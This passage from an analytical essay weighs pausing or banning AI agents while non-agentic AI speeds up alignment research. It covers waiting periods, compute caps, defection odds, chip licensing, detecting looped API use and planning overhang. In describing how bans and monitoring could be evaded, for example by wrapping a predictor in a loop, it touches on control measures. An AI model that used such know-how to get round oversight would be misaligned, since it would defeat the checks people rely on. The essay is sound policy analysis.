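The formula behind Gwern's argument about human reviewers applies here. If non-agentic AI can't speed up a share h of the work, k can't exceed 1/h, even if the rest takes no time. Up to half of the work could stay at human speed for k to reach 2, but at most 2.5% could for k to reach 40. Checking the conceptual arguments could easily take more than that, so a wait of 60 to 90 days is almost certainly too short for this purpose by itself.

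Amodei does not say it would be enough. His waiting period would apply to every significantly more capable model, but the repeated delays may not add up to much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these are the middle values of very wide ranges.

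Anthropic has also taken smaller steps by itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training a model. Lifland says the delay lasted six weeks. He estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland expects this would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

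A short delay can still matter in a close case, because researchers can start work before the restraint begins. If the research needs five years and dangerous agents would otherwise arrive in four years and 11 months, a two-month delay gives researchers enough time to finish. But nobody would know in advance that the timing was so close.

The restraint may also weaken over time. Aguirre expects caps on computing to become harder to maintain over the next decade, partly because developers find ways to get the same performance with less computing. He cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Suppose this applied to all AI, and that a dangerous agent would need 100 times as much computing as the cap allows. The cap would then prevent developers from building it for ln(100)/ln(2.5), or about 5.0 years, barely long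 enough for the research in the example.

However, non-agentic AI could also help developers find more efficient methods. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of 5 each year, the same cap would last only 2.9 years. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason why AI may speed up capabilities more than alignment. Developers can measure progress in capabilities, for example by revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas only fallible human judgement can assess alignment. A stop-gap therefore works much better if the restraint also covers using non-agentic AI to build more powerful systems, as Amodei's waiting period would.

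### If somebody defects

An agreement not to build dangerous AI agents ends when anyone capable of building one decides to ignore it. Suppose five countries could build one, and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement each year. The chance that all of them keep it for five years is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If better non-agentic AI doubled the pace of research, raising k from 2 to 4, the agreement would have to last only two and a half years, and the chance would rise to about 53%. Faster research makes it less likely that a country will break the agreement before the research is finished, but the agreement is still needed.

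Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

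Aguirre proposes dealing with defection by controlling the hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Governments could require chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also show where it is. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

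Such controls are better suited to limiting computing than to banning agents. A meter on a chip can count operations, but inspectors can't tell from the count whether the chip is forecasting the weather or running an agent. The rules that are easiest to enforce between rival countries therefore do little to favour non-agentic AI. A ban on agents that still allowed non-agentic tools would also require inspectors to find out what people were using their models for, which governments may be less willing to allow.

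### Converting tools during a ban

A ban on agents would also be hard to enforce if anyone could turn a permitted tool into one. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to be bad at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the stop-gap less useful. For example, an alignment researcher couldn't use such an oracle to decide which experiment to run next, so k would be lower.

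A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also look for accounts that send hundreds of requests an hour, each containing the result of the last step and a prompt for the next. This pattern suggests that a program rather than a person is carrying out the steps. The developer cannot do this once people have downloaded the model, and Aguirre would strictly limit the public release of powerful systems for similar reasons.

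The law could also define an agent by what it does. *Position* (2025) argues that governments should regulate AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Under such a rule, a predictor in a loop would count as an agent even if its developer never trained it to pursue a goal. A regulator might, for example, allow ten steps between human approvals but not 1,000.

Converting a predictor into an agent is also less of a threat while simple loops work as badly as Auto-GPT did. Training agents on their results made them much better at long tasks, but at the frontier this training takes a great deal of computing power, so the resource controls proposed by Cohen and colleagues could restrict it. If predictors become good enough to complete long tasks without such training, a loop that anyone can write would be enough to break the ban.

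### Better planners for later agents

Even a ban that nobody broke could make the agents that came after it more dangerous. Suppose governments ban agents for five years while non-agentic systems become much better at forecasting and planning. The first agent after the ban could use one of these systems to plan, even if it planned poorly itself. People would then miss the stage when agents are weak enough that people can survive their mistakes and learn from them. This is a *planning overhang*, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which enough chips already exist to run a new AI on a huge scale as soon as someone builds it.

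The jump in agents' abilities after a ban could be large. If planning ability doubled every seven months throughout a five-year ban, as METR's time horizons did up to early 2025, it would increase about 380-fold. People who had last dealt with agents that managed one-day tasks could suddenly face agents that managed tasks lasting more than a year. This assumes that an agent could use all of the improvement at once, which is probably too pessimistic, since Auto-GPT gained much less from GPT-4's knowledge than a person could.

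One version of the argument concludes that people should build agents sooner and hold back planning tools. Humans can already plan at a human level, so a tool that reaches that level would help them little, but it would greatly help an agent that could not plan before. One reply is that people would also gain from the tool once it passed the human level, and could use it to defend themselves. By late 2026, developers had built agents on the same models that people used for advice, so there was little overhang, and holding back the tools would now mostly deprive people of help.

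A ban on agents could create the overhang again. If T/k is less than R, people will know how to build safe agents by the time the ban ends, and good planners will be useful to those agents too. If it is greater, people will face stronger agents without knowing how to make them safe. The overhang therefore makes overestimating k more dangerous.

Governments could reduce the overhang by slowing planners as well as agents. A ban on agents alone, like the one Cohen and colleagues propose, would let the overhang grow fastest. Aguirre's caps on computing would limit it, but they would also slow the tools people rely on for research and other benefits. Alignment research that only makes tools more accurate adds to the overhang, but methods for inspecting a model's reasoning could still protect people once the model became part of an agent.

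### Effort taken from lasting solutions

A stop-gap can also use up people and money that a lasting solution needs. Carlsmith considers several versions of this worry about using AI for safety research. People may become complacent because they expect AI to solve the problem, companies may use the idea as an excuse to build dangerous systems, and it may distract from efforts to slow AI down.

He takes the risk of complacency seriously, and says people need detailed plans for the work that humans still have to do. He responds to the concern that companies will use the idea as cover by saying that people should judge it on its merits and find other ways to prevent its misuse. He believes it deserves a substantial share of the effort, so he doesn't consider it a distraction. But he also thinks slowing AI down is extremely important even if the automation succeeds, because rushing to do all the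 research during a period of explosive progress would be very dangerous.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much effort is worth putting into a stop-gap. Suppose a fifth of alignment researchers leave their work to build non-agentic AI, and the rest progress at four fifths of the old speed. T rises from 10 years to 12.5, so non-agentic AI has to make the remaining researchers more than 1.25 times as fast to save any time. If k is 2, the research takes 6.25 years instead of five, so the six-year restraint is no longer long enough. The loss would be smaller if the builders came from outside the field, or if their work stayed useful after the ban, for example if LawZero's predictor also served as a guardrail for the agents people then built.
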